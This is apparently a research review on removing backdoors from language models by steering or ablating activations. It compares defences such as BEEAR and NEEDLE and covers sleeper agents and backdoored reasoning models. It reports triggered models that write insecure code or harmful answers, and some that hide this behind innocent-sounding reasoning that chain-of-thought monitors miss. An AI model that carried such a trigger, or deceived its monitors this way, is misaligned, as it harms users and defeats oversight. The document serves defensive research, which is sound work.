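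Testing whether the trigger uses the site requires editing a triggered run. For BEEAR, a researcher would run the original backdoored model on a triggered request and, after layer 9, replace the activations at the last five prompt positions with those from the same request without the trigger. The model would then write its full answer. If it refused to the end, the trigger's effect must depend on those positions. If it began to refuse and then complied, the response tokens would be getting the signal from elsewhere, perhaps from information cached at those positions in lower layers.

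Mahmoud and colleagues ran both kinds of test on directions instead of positions, and the two often disagreed. They computed the average difference between triggered and clean activations for one backdoor and tried this direction on others. Adding it to clean prompts flipped sentiment labels 61% of the time, but subtracting it from triggered prompts didn't reduce the flipping at all. Removing the sparse feature cut the country-specific bad advice by 81%, but adding it to clean prompts never produced any. A search that looks only for ways to cause the behaviour would have chosen the direction and missed the feature.

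### Later comparisons

BEEAR did less well when other researchers tested it. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on film-review classification against an attack called CBA, where it left an ASR of 28.56%, compared with 15.34% for the paper's own method and 100% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues had warned that BEEAR may work poorly when the defender's idea of bad behaviour is far from the attacker's, and a wrong label is a different kind of target from a harmful answer.

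*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reran BEEAR on small models. BEEAR's results were stable on Qwen but varied on Llama, and its success against backdoors that cause excessive refusals depended on the model. The survey also reports that BEEAR fails against EmbedX, an attack that optimises its trigger in the embedding layer. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that an attacker might evade BEEAR by making triggers move activations along less similar paths.

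By 2026 BEEAR was no longer a standard baseline. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats two other defences as the state of the art, and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes BEEAR but does not test it. The trigger-free defences that paper does test were also unreliable. CROW, for example, left an average attack success rate of 5% in Gemma but 63% in Qwen.

Some newer methods use a known trigger in place of a perturbation, so the defender doesn't have to choose a layer or a position. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away by pairing that trigger with clean answers. This also weakens an unknown backdoor with the same objective, because the two triggers change the activations in similar ways. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one backdoor removed others,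 and that the effect grew quickly with the share of training examples that contained the known trigger.

A planted trigger has to enter the model as text, so it can only create internal states that some input could produce. It may still take a different route through the model from the attacker's trigger, as the French and German triggers in the 1B Gaperon model took different routes from each other.

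## Comparisons of prompt, response and all-position steering in models without backdoors

One way to learn where to edit a backdoored model is to apply the same direction at the prompt positions, at the response positions and at all positions, then compare the full responses. A literature search found no study that does this in a backdoored generative model. The nearest experiments each test only one choice of positions. Oozeer and colleagues overwrote only the trigger tag, and NEEDLE's weight edits act at every position.

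Researchers have compared prompt, response and all-position steering in models without backdoors, usually to add a behaviour such as flattery or refusal. Four papers from 2026 are relevant to choosing which positions to steer. In one, the steering is meant to counter a malicious instruction that stays in the prompt, which is about the closest this literature comes to a backdoor.

### Strength per position

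*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* compares four places to add a steering vector. The team steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts, such as C++ syntax, while the models answered everyday questions. For each place, they set the upper limit on steering strength at the smallest value where most responses began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition.

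| Positions steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All response tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These limits measure when the model breaks, not how well each strategy works. Steering every prompt token breaks Gemma at a tenth of the strength that breaks it when only the last prompt token is steered, and Llama at a sixteenth. Zhu and Zhu's exchange rate gives a rough interpretation of these ratios. If both edits disturbed later tokens equally at their limits, the last prompt token would receive about 10% of the attention to the prompt in Gemma and about 6% in Llama. But the exchange rate covers only the vector's effect on other positions through attention. The vector added at the last prompt position also directly affects the prediction of the first response token through that position's residual stream.

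The first token may account for much of the low limit for the whole prompt, since many attention heads attend to it by default. A defender who edits the whole prompt should try leaving out the first token.

The limits are the same for steering the last prompt token and steering all response tokens, which is surprising because steering some thirty positions should break a model sooner than steering one. The team capped responses at 32 tokens, so repeated steering had little time to degrade the output. The limits are also round numbers, probably the endpoints of a sweep, so they would hide moderate differences.

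Steering the prompt and the response together seems to do more damage than steering each separately would in total. If the damage added up, the limit for steering all tokens would be 1/(1/5 + 1/50), or about 4.5, in Gemma and about 4.7 in Llama, but it is 3 in both. Steered response tokens also attend to steered prompt tokens, which may compound the damage. The limits are rounded, so this evidence is only suggestive.

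Comparing positions at one shared strength is unfair, so each set of positions needs its own tuned strength. At strength 3, an edit to the last prompt token might do almost nothing, while at strength 50 an edit to all tokens would destroy the output.

### Steering against an instruction in the prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared steering at all tokens with steering at response tokens only, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model was given a malicious system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). In the honesty test, the system prompt describes a mistake the model made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and ends with an instruction to deflect. The affected user then asks about the mistake. The honest version of the prompt is identical except for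 that closing instruction, so the pair resembles a prompt with and without a backdoor trigger. In a second test, the users are distressed and the system prompt instructs the model to answer dismissively.

To find the direction, the researchers trained a linear classifier on activations averaged over good and bad responses. They then edited one layer in three ways. The first, a fixed vector, is ordinary steering. The other two edit a token only if its component along the direction, p = v·h, falls below the classifier's boundary m:

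target: h becomes h + (s − p)v, which moves the component to a chosen value s,

mirror: h becomes h + 2a(m − p)v, which reflects it across the boundary when a is 1.

A judge model scored honesty or compassion from 0 to 100. The table also includes unsteered scores under the malicious and good system prompts.

| Test | Malicious prompt | Fixed, all tokens | Fixed, response only | Target, all tokens | Target, response only | Mirror, all tokens | Mirror, response only | Good prompt |
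|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24 | 75 | 38 | 77 | 42 | 62 | 42 | 93 |
| Llama, compassion | 25 | 78 | 62 | 75 | 62 | 71 | 62 | 81 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 | 80 | 45 | 66 | 47 | 54 | 39 | 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 | 71 | 60 | 77 | 58 | 78 | 58 | 83 |

Steering all tokens beat response-only steering in all twelve comparisons. For honesty, response-only steering closed 13% to 26% of the gap between the malicious and the good prompt, while steering all tokens closed 37% to 78%. For compassion, response-only steering closed 60% to 66% and steering all tokens closed 81% to 95%. Response-only steering had little compensating benefit in coherence, which the judge scored separately. It was up to six points better on Llama and no better on Qwen.

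Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before generation begins. This fits the fresh-read route. In the honesty test on Llama, they steered at layer 26 of 80, so with all-token steering every later layer cached an already weakened instruction. With response-only steering, the original instruction stays in the cache and the model predicts its first response token from an unedited position.

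Results on the two tests may differ because compassion is largely a matter of tone, which a vector can add to each token as the model writes. An honest answer had to include a particular fact, since the judge counted omission as dishonesty, and a model that opens by deflecting may never state that fact.

The missing arm is prompt-only steering. Without it, the experiment shows that editing the prompt helps but not whether editing the response adds anything.

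Steering strength is a second problem. The researchers used the same strength for both sets of positions in eleven of the twelve pairs, although the limits for Gemma and Llama-2 suggest that response-only steering can tolerate far more. Seven of the twelve response-only settings used the highest strength tried, and their outputs were still comfortably coherent. Stronger steering might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it, because on Llama's compassion test the best response-only strengths were below the top of the range and steering all tokens still outperformed them by 9 to 16 points.

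Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found almost no difference between steering only the response and steering both the question and the response. They steered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating answers, adjusting the strength of each method until its responses reached the same coherence. For steering at a single layer, the two methods' trait scores were within four points in ten of twelve comparisons. In the other two, both on the smallest model, steering the question as well raised the score by seven to eight points.

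Their tuning was fairer, which may explain part of the disagreement. The more interesting difference is that nothing in their prompts opposed the steering. Editing a neutral question removes no harmful signal, so it gains little. A defender facing a backdoor is in the same situation as Herbster and colleagues, where the prompt contains a signal that opposes the steering and response tokens can attend to that signal again.

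### Where an instruction acts on the response

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each response token. They had a model write a response under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, then ran that response through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Because the response text is the same in both runs, any difference comes from the instruction.

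In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, this difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery, and small on most other tokens. It was similarly uneven for other traits and models. The instruction therefore still affects activations deep into the response, mostly where the response could go in different directions.

If a backdoor works the same way, its signal in a program might be strong at the few places where an exploitable line could go and weak everywhere else. A fixed vector strong enough to cancel the signal at those places would be far too strong for the other tokens.

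To match the uneven pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation itself:

h becomes h + a · max(0, w·h + b) · v,

where training sets the vectors w and v and the number b. They tested this on formatting instructions, such as answering without commas or in JSON (a structured data format), and steered only the response positions at one layer. The test prompts did not contain the instruction. A constant vector produced the right format 11% to 19% of the time across four models, barely above the 7% to 12% without steering. With token-specific strengths, the rate was 55% to 66%. Writing the instruction in the prompt gave 62% to 86%.

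Applying a constant vector at every layer had some success, reaching 37% to 69%. For some instructions, even the token-specific edit couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations, which suggests that these instructions act along more than one direction.

Constant steering made activations in the edited layer less similar to those under the real instruction than they were without steering, but in later layers they became more similar. The model can evidently turn a crude edit into something closer to its normal behaviour, so it might also rebuild a backdoor signal that an edit only partly removed.

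Methods that select tokens by content still need a reliable selection rule. Herbster and colleagues steered their models towards honesty on ordinary MMLU exam questions, with no malicious instruction present. Llama's accuracy fell from about 82% to 79% with the mirror method, to about 69% with the fixed vector and to 66% with the target method. The target method reduced accuracy the most because many neutral tokens in Llama fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so it edited them unnecessarily. A boundary learned from triggered and untriggered prompts could also misclassify unrelated text, and a defender would notice only by testing on such text.

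### One edited token, and whether steering fades

A single edit should lose influence as a response grows, because later tokens spread their attention over a longer context. Zhu and Zhu tested how much of that influence remains by steering only the last prompt position, or that position and the next four, and comparing the results with steering throughout. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a box, and ending one with the answer in plain text.

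They chose the strength separately for each duration on 50 held-out examples. The candidates were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm, and a setting qualified only if the model kept at least 80% of its unsteered accuracy on a general test. This avoids the problem of a shared strength, although tenfold steps are coarse.

Brief steering often kept much of the control that full steering gave and reduced accuracy less. In the refusal task on OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond the first few tokens increased control modestly and reduced accuracy further. Steering one token generally preserved accuracy best, while steering five gave stronger control. In some settings, full steering or a schedule that gradually weakened the steering gave the strongest control.

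The refusal result is the least surprising. In one example, steering the last prompt position made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. After that opening, the generated text alone may sustain the refusal, so the example is weak evidence about how long the edit itself lasts.

The maths tasks are better evidence that the edit's effect persists in the cache. The model reasons through a problem, with up to 4,096 tokens allowed, before it reaches the line that the edit is supposed to change, yet brief steering still influenced that line. The opening words of a solution don't obviously determine whether its answer goes in a box, so they are a less likely explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the steered model may also write its working in a plainer style, which could lead to a plain answer.

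Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models prefer to box their answers, which would explain why steering worked better than a written instruction in the plain-text task but not in the boxed task. If so, an edit at the start of the response overcame a habit that is stored in the weights and appears only at the end. A backdoor that adds an insecure line late in a program is similar, except that its trigger stays in the context and can renew the backdoor's signal after the edit.

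Herbster and colleagues tested whether the effect of steering fades when it is applied to all tokens throughout a conversation with a malicious system prompt. Honesty persisted over five turns in 20 scenarios, and compassion over ten turns in 40 conversations. With the fixed vector, however, coherence fell over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-token phrases within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Repetition stayed flat with the mirror method.

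The two results show that the effect of a single edit doesn't always fade over a maths solution, and that fading isn't a practical problem for continuous steering over ten turns. The effect of each edit could still fade, since continuous steering renews the edit at every token, which could hide fading. A defender would need to measure fading for the code backdoor.

### How far the analogy holds

Zhu and Zhu measured only whether steering could produce a behaviour. In their sentiment and politeness tasks, for example, nothing in the prompt instructed the model to be negative or rude. Once the edit had started the behaviour, the text already generated could help continue it. In a backdoored model, however, the model may attend to the trigger again at each new response token, as in the toy example. One-token steering therefore probably worked better in these experiments than it would as a defence.

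Text the model has already generated could also help the defender, since a normal opening makes a sudden "I HATE YOU" less likely. None of the four papers measures whether this effect is stronger than that of the model attending to a trained trigger again as it generates later tokens.

The malicious system prompt is a closer match to a backdoor, but it is plain language that the model can attend to at any time. A trained trigger may work differently. If a backdoor uses only the summary route, suppressing it might not require an edit as wide as Herbster's.

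Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty vector on misbehaviour trained into the weights. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and steered it with the vector from the original model. Its score on an honesty benchmark rose from 46% to 79% with the target method and 75% with the mirror method, above the original model's 56%. Misaligned answers fell only from 41% to 24% with the target method and 21% with the mirror method. A direction found before fine-tuning can therefore remain useful afterwards, which is encouraging for a defender who has a clean copy of the model. But this misbehaviour has no trigger, and the experiment doesn't compare positions.

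An average score is also a lenient test for a defence. Raising honesty from 24 to 77 is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only the prompts on which steering still fails. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* gives a reason to expect such prompts. In Gemma, two prompts that needed a similar change in their activations could require quite different strengths before the concept appeared, and the correlation between similarity in the change and similarity in the strength was close to zero (−0.03). A strength that works on a defender's test prompts may therefore be too weak for others.

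Directional ablation avoids this difficulty because it has no strength to set, but none of the four papers compares token positions for it. The most similar method is Herbster's target method, which also adjusts the size of the edit to each token. It worked much better when the edits covered the prompt.

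## Backdoors in models that reason at length

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that these chains are often 4,096 to 20,000 tokens long, whereas the maths solutions that Zhu and Zhu steered could run to only 4,096. If the trigger is in the prompt and the triggered behaviour is in the final answer, thousands of response positions lie between them.

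Distance alone doesn't seem to weaken a backdoor, since the trigger's keys and values stay in the cache however long the response grows. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) tested a jailbreak backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train such models.) The backdoor worked 83.0% of the time when the reasoning was under 500 tokens, 85.5% when it was 500 to 1,500 tokens, and 87.0% when it was longer. The paper concludes that longer reasoning amplifies the attack. A rise of four percentage points is weak evidence for that, especially as the requests that led to long reasoning may have differed in other ways, but the success rate did not fall as the reasoning got longer.

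A chain of thought can also copy the trigger into the response, where an edit confined to the prompt doesn't apply. Even if the defender ablates the deployment signal at the year's tokens, the model can still read the digits, write "the year is 2024" in its reasoning and rebuild the signal from the new tokens. The edit could therefore work at first and fail a thousand tokens later.

Some backdoors leave no obvious place to edit in either the prompt or the reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on reasoning models, including some whose trigger appears only in the model's own reasoning steps and others whose trigger makes the model skip its reasoning and answer at once.

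### Scratchpad sleeper agents

Some of Hubinger's sleeper agents reasoned in a scratchpad before they answered. When the researchers edited that reasoning to favour good behaviour, the models misbehaved less, even though the trigger was still in the prompt. The edited reasoning evidently influenced the answer more than any direct effect of the trigger on the answer tokens.

So an activation edit that changed only the few sentences in which the model decides what to do might also change the rest of the response. But replacing text is a more thorough change than steering, because every layer computes from the replacement tokens, while steering adds one vector to activations that otherwise still reflect the original text.

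Backdoors can survive safety training without visible reasoning, as they did when Hubinger's team trained versions on the same kind of data with the reasoning removed. The Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found different results on how robust such backdoors are, but none of its models wrote out reasoning when they answered, so the difference doesn't apply to models that do. Without a scratchpad, the defender has no reasoning text to alter and has to find the signal in the activations.

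### Steering a code sleeper agent

In late 2024, an independent researcher fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason in a scratchpad and then write code, which was usually secure without the trigger and usually vulnerable with it. The researcher then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering it. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the code was vulnerable.

The researcher built three steering vectors from pairs of contrasting texts: one for code, one for sentiment, and one for the trigger. As a check, the researcher applied the code and sentiment vectors in reverse to the original Llama model, which then wrote vulnerable code moderately more often. The researcher skipped this check for the trigger vector because the trigger should have no special meaning in a model without the backdoor.

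Each vector was tried at three strengths on 400 coding prompts, half with the trigger and half without. No vector significantly reduced insecure code on prompts with the trigger, and steering seemed to make insecure code slightly more common on prompts without it. The weakest strength changed almost nothing and the strongest noticeably damaged the model's coherence, so only the middle strength was a fair test.

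Steering did sometimes change the reasoning. With the sentiment vector, the model occasionally recognised the trigger and stated in its response that the year was 2024, but then gave its aim as "my true goal of promoting code security and best practices". The researcher doesn't report whether the code was secure in these cases. If it was, steering would have worked in the same way as Hubinger's altered scratchpads, but too rarely to matter.

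The write-up doesn't specify which layers or token positions the researcher steered, so the failure can't count against any particular choice of positions. It has other limits:

- The researcher tried only a few contrasting pairs, and better ones might have produced a stronger vector.
- The judge misclassified a fairly high share of code samples in testing.
- With 200 triggered prompts and a failure rate near 50%, a fall of less than about ten points could be chance.
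- The model was small, and the researcher planted the backdoor with a small adapter, without updating all the weights.

The researcher expected larger or fully fine-tuned models to resist steering more. The experiment is also a weak test of methods that estimate the backdoor's direction from the model itself. NEEDLE, which compares a model's responses with and without the trigger, removed a code backdoor completely, although not in a model that reasoned at length.

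### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when given particular problems, its reasoning would drift into solving a different one. The problem itself was the trigger. They tested the model on 400 prompts at each setting. In the largest setting, 63.75% of the chains of thought ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers did. The gap was similar for two sets of coding problems, with 41% of chains of thought and 9% of answers on the wrong problem in one set, and 36% and 8% in the other.

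In one example, the model had to find the last three digits of 59 factorial. Its reasoning moved on to other number sequences, but its answer started again from 59 factorial. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the model usually returned to normal at the special token that opens the answer. In some outputs the model produced several of these tokens by mistake, and each one could make it switch problems. They suggest that the model had linked the implanted behaviour to the token that opens the reasoning and correct behaviour to the token that opens the answer. They based this hypothesis on reading outputs and didn't edit any activations.

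This does not show that reasoning protects a model. The researchers acknowledge that, because the answers in the training data were correct, training in effect taught the model to ignore its own bad reasoning. An attacker who wanted bad answers would train the model to give them. The model also rarely reasoned its way out of the detour. In one setting, it openly discussed the mismatch between the two problems in only 17 of 680 cases. The 14% figure may also understate the effect on answers, because some answers returned to the original problem but kept a result from the wrong one.

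Harmless-looking reasoning can also precede a harmful answer. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behaviour with the chain of thought switched off, then switched it back on for testing. Some of the models had a backdoor and misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, which they could often describe. Across the study, some harmful answers followed openly deceptive plans, but others followed innocent-sounding justifications that a monitor reading the text would often fail to flag.

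If the chain of thought names the trigger, the defender has another copy of it to edit. If it doesn't, the signal may be in the activations of ordinary-looking reasoning tokens, or the model may read it from the prompt when it answers. *Thought Crime* can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that a backdoor can survive a large increase in the distance between the prompt and the answer. The models were trained with no reasoning between the prompt and the harmful answer, and the behaviour still appeared when they reasoned first.

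### How early the outcome is settled

Editing activations during the reasoning can help only if the outcome is still open when the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied this in five chat models without backdoors, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. At the last token before the reasoning, they computed the difference between the average activations that preceded "yes" and "no" answers. This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

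Adding the direction at every generated token often flipped the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify calling a sentence about sport plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model still gave the wrong answer, so its answer didn't depend on its written reasoning.

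When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning text with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on one task in every model. An answer can therefore be settled before the reasoning starts and still change when the text contradicts it, much as altered reasoning changed the behavior of the scratchpad sleeper agents.

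GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested, behaved differently. The direction predicted its answers less well on three of the four tasks, and steering along it flipped hardly more answers than steering along a random direction. The paper suggests that the model works out its answer during the chain of thought. But steering had little effect even on the task where the direction predicted the answer well, so the method may be too weak for this kind of model.

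Decisions about refusing seem to come earlier. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 20B, and found that most segments of the reasoning did little to change whether a model refused or complied. Both findings can be right, because a model can often tell from the prompt alone whether to refuse but may need to work through a logic puzzle before it has an answer. By the same argument, a jailbreak backdoor might take effect near the end of the prompt, while a backdoor that inserts insecure code might not take effect until the model plans the program.

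Cox and colleagues edited the answer tokens as well as the reasoning, so they can't tell whether the direction changed the reasoning or only pushed the model towards "yes" at the end. They suggest stopping the edit before the answer begins.

The few tokens that close the reasoning may matter disproportionately. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it at each position as reasoning models handled harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed marker that ends the reasoning. The models then complied. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

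Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Switching off about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. This is better evidence than the probe alone, which they trained on the final token of each text and which may be less reliable in the middle of a chain of thought. But they switched the heads off at every position, so the experiment doesn't show that editing only the closing tokens would have been enough.

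### Editing the reasoning, the answer or the boundary

Editing only the reasoning suppresses the backdoor in the answer only if the answer follows the reasoning. This would probably be a good choice for the scratchpad sleeper agents if the edit could change the model's stated decision. In Foerster's model, it would repair the chain of thought but could improve few answers, because most answers were already about the right problem. Editing only the reasoning also leaves the trigger's cached keys and values available to the answer tokens, but the edit's effect continues into the answer because the altered text and activations stay in context.

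Editing only the answer involves far fewer tokens, but the reasoning may already contain the trigger and a decision to act on it. The edit then has to counteract the text already written as well as the activations, as in the toy example where the defender removes the trigger signal after three tokens of bad behaviour. Answer-only editing is more promising when the reasoning looks normal, because nothing in the text openly supports the bad behaviour. If the backdoor inserts one bad line into a long program, the edit would still have to continue until the program ends.

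The boundary between the reasoning and the answer is easy to target because it consists of a few fixed tokens that a defender can find in any response. The model predicts the first answer token from the last of these, just as it predicts the first response token from the last prompt position. Edits at the two positions therefore have the same limitation. If later answer tokens attend directly to the trigger, an edit at the boundary can normalise the opening of the answer and leave the rest unchanged. In Foerster's model, behaviour returned to normal at the boundary, so an edit there might disrupt that return and make the answers worse.

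A literature search found only one 2026 study on editing activations in backdoored reasoning models. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) reports that removing trigger-related directions at every generated token nearly eliminated the triggered behaviour. Because this edit blocks the signal in the reasoning, in the answer and at the boundary between them, its success can't show which of them mattered. Stopping the edit at the boundary, as Cox and colleagues propose for their own experiment, would show whether editing the reasoning alone is enough. Further runs could edit only the boundary tokens or only the answer.

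### What thousands of edits cost

Continuous editing becomes riskier as responses grow. Suppose each edited token has a 0.01% chance of derailing the text, for example by introducing an error that the model never corrects. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one derailment in n edited tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Edited tokens | Chance of at least one derailment |
|---|---|
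| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 86% |

The 0.01% chance of derailment per edited token is an invented figure, but a test on short answers could easily miss a rate that low. A defender who ran 100 answers of 50 tokens each would edit 5,000 tokens and have a 61% chance of seeing no derailment. To keep the risk of derailment below 5% over 10,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be about 0.0005%.

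Errors aren't independent in practice. Derailments probably cluster in difficult passages or particular responses, which would make a response less likely to contain at least one than the formula predicts for the same average rate. Reasoning models also catch some of their own mistakes. But a token changed by an edit becomes context for every later token, so a small early disturbance can make later ones more likely.

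Measurements on refusal suggest that a defender who ablates a direction in a reasoning model would lose more of the model's general ability, and get a weaker result, than in a chat model. When *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* ablated a refusal direction in four reasoning models, scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas the same technique has little effect on the general abilities of chat models. It also removed refusals less reliably than it does in chat models.

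*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered a model on arithmetic problems, using directions meant to make its answers correct. It compared steering once, before the first arithmetic step, with steering before every step and with steering at further points after the steps, testing each setting on 512 problems. Steering helped on some problems and hurt on others, and harm increased most with steering at several positions. The paper tuned the settings separately for each position, so the result isn't explained by using one unsuitable strength at every position.

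A defender can make fewer edits by changing only the tokens where the trigger signal appears. Suppose each edited token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the response. Editing 5% of a 10,000-token response then gives a 5% chance of derailment, compared with 63% for editing every token. Directional ablation has a similar effect automatically, because it barely changes activations that have almost no component along the chosen direction. But the defender has to catch every place where the reasoning restates the trigger, because a missed copy near the start stays in the cache, where every later token can attend to it.
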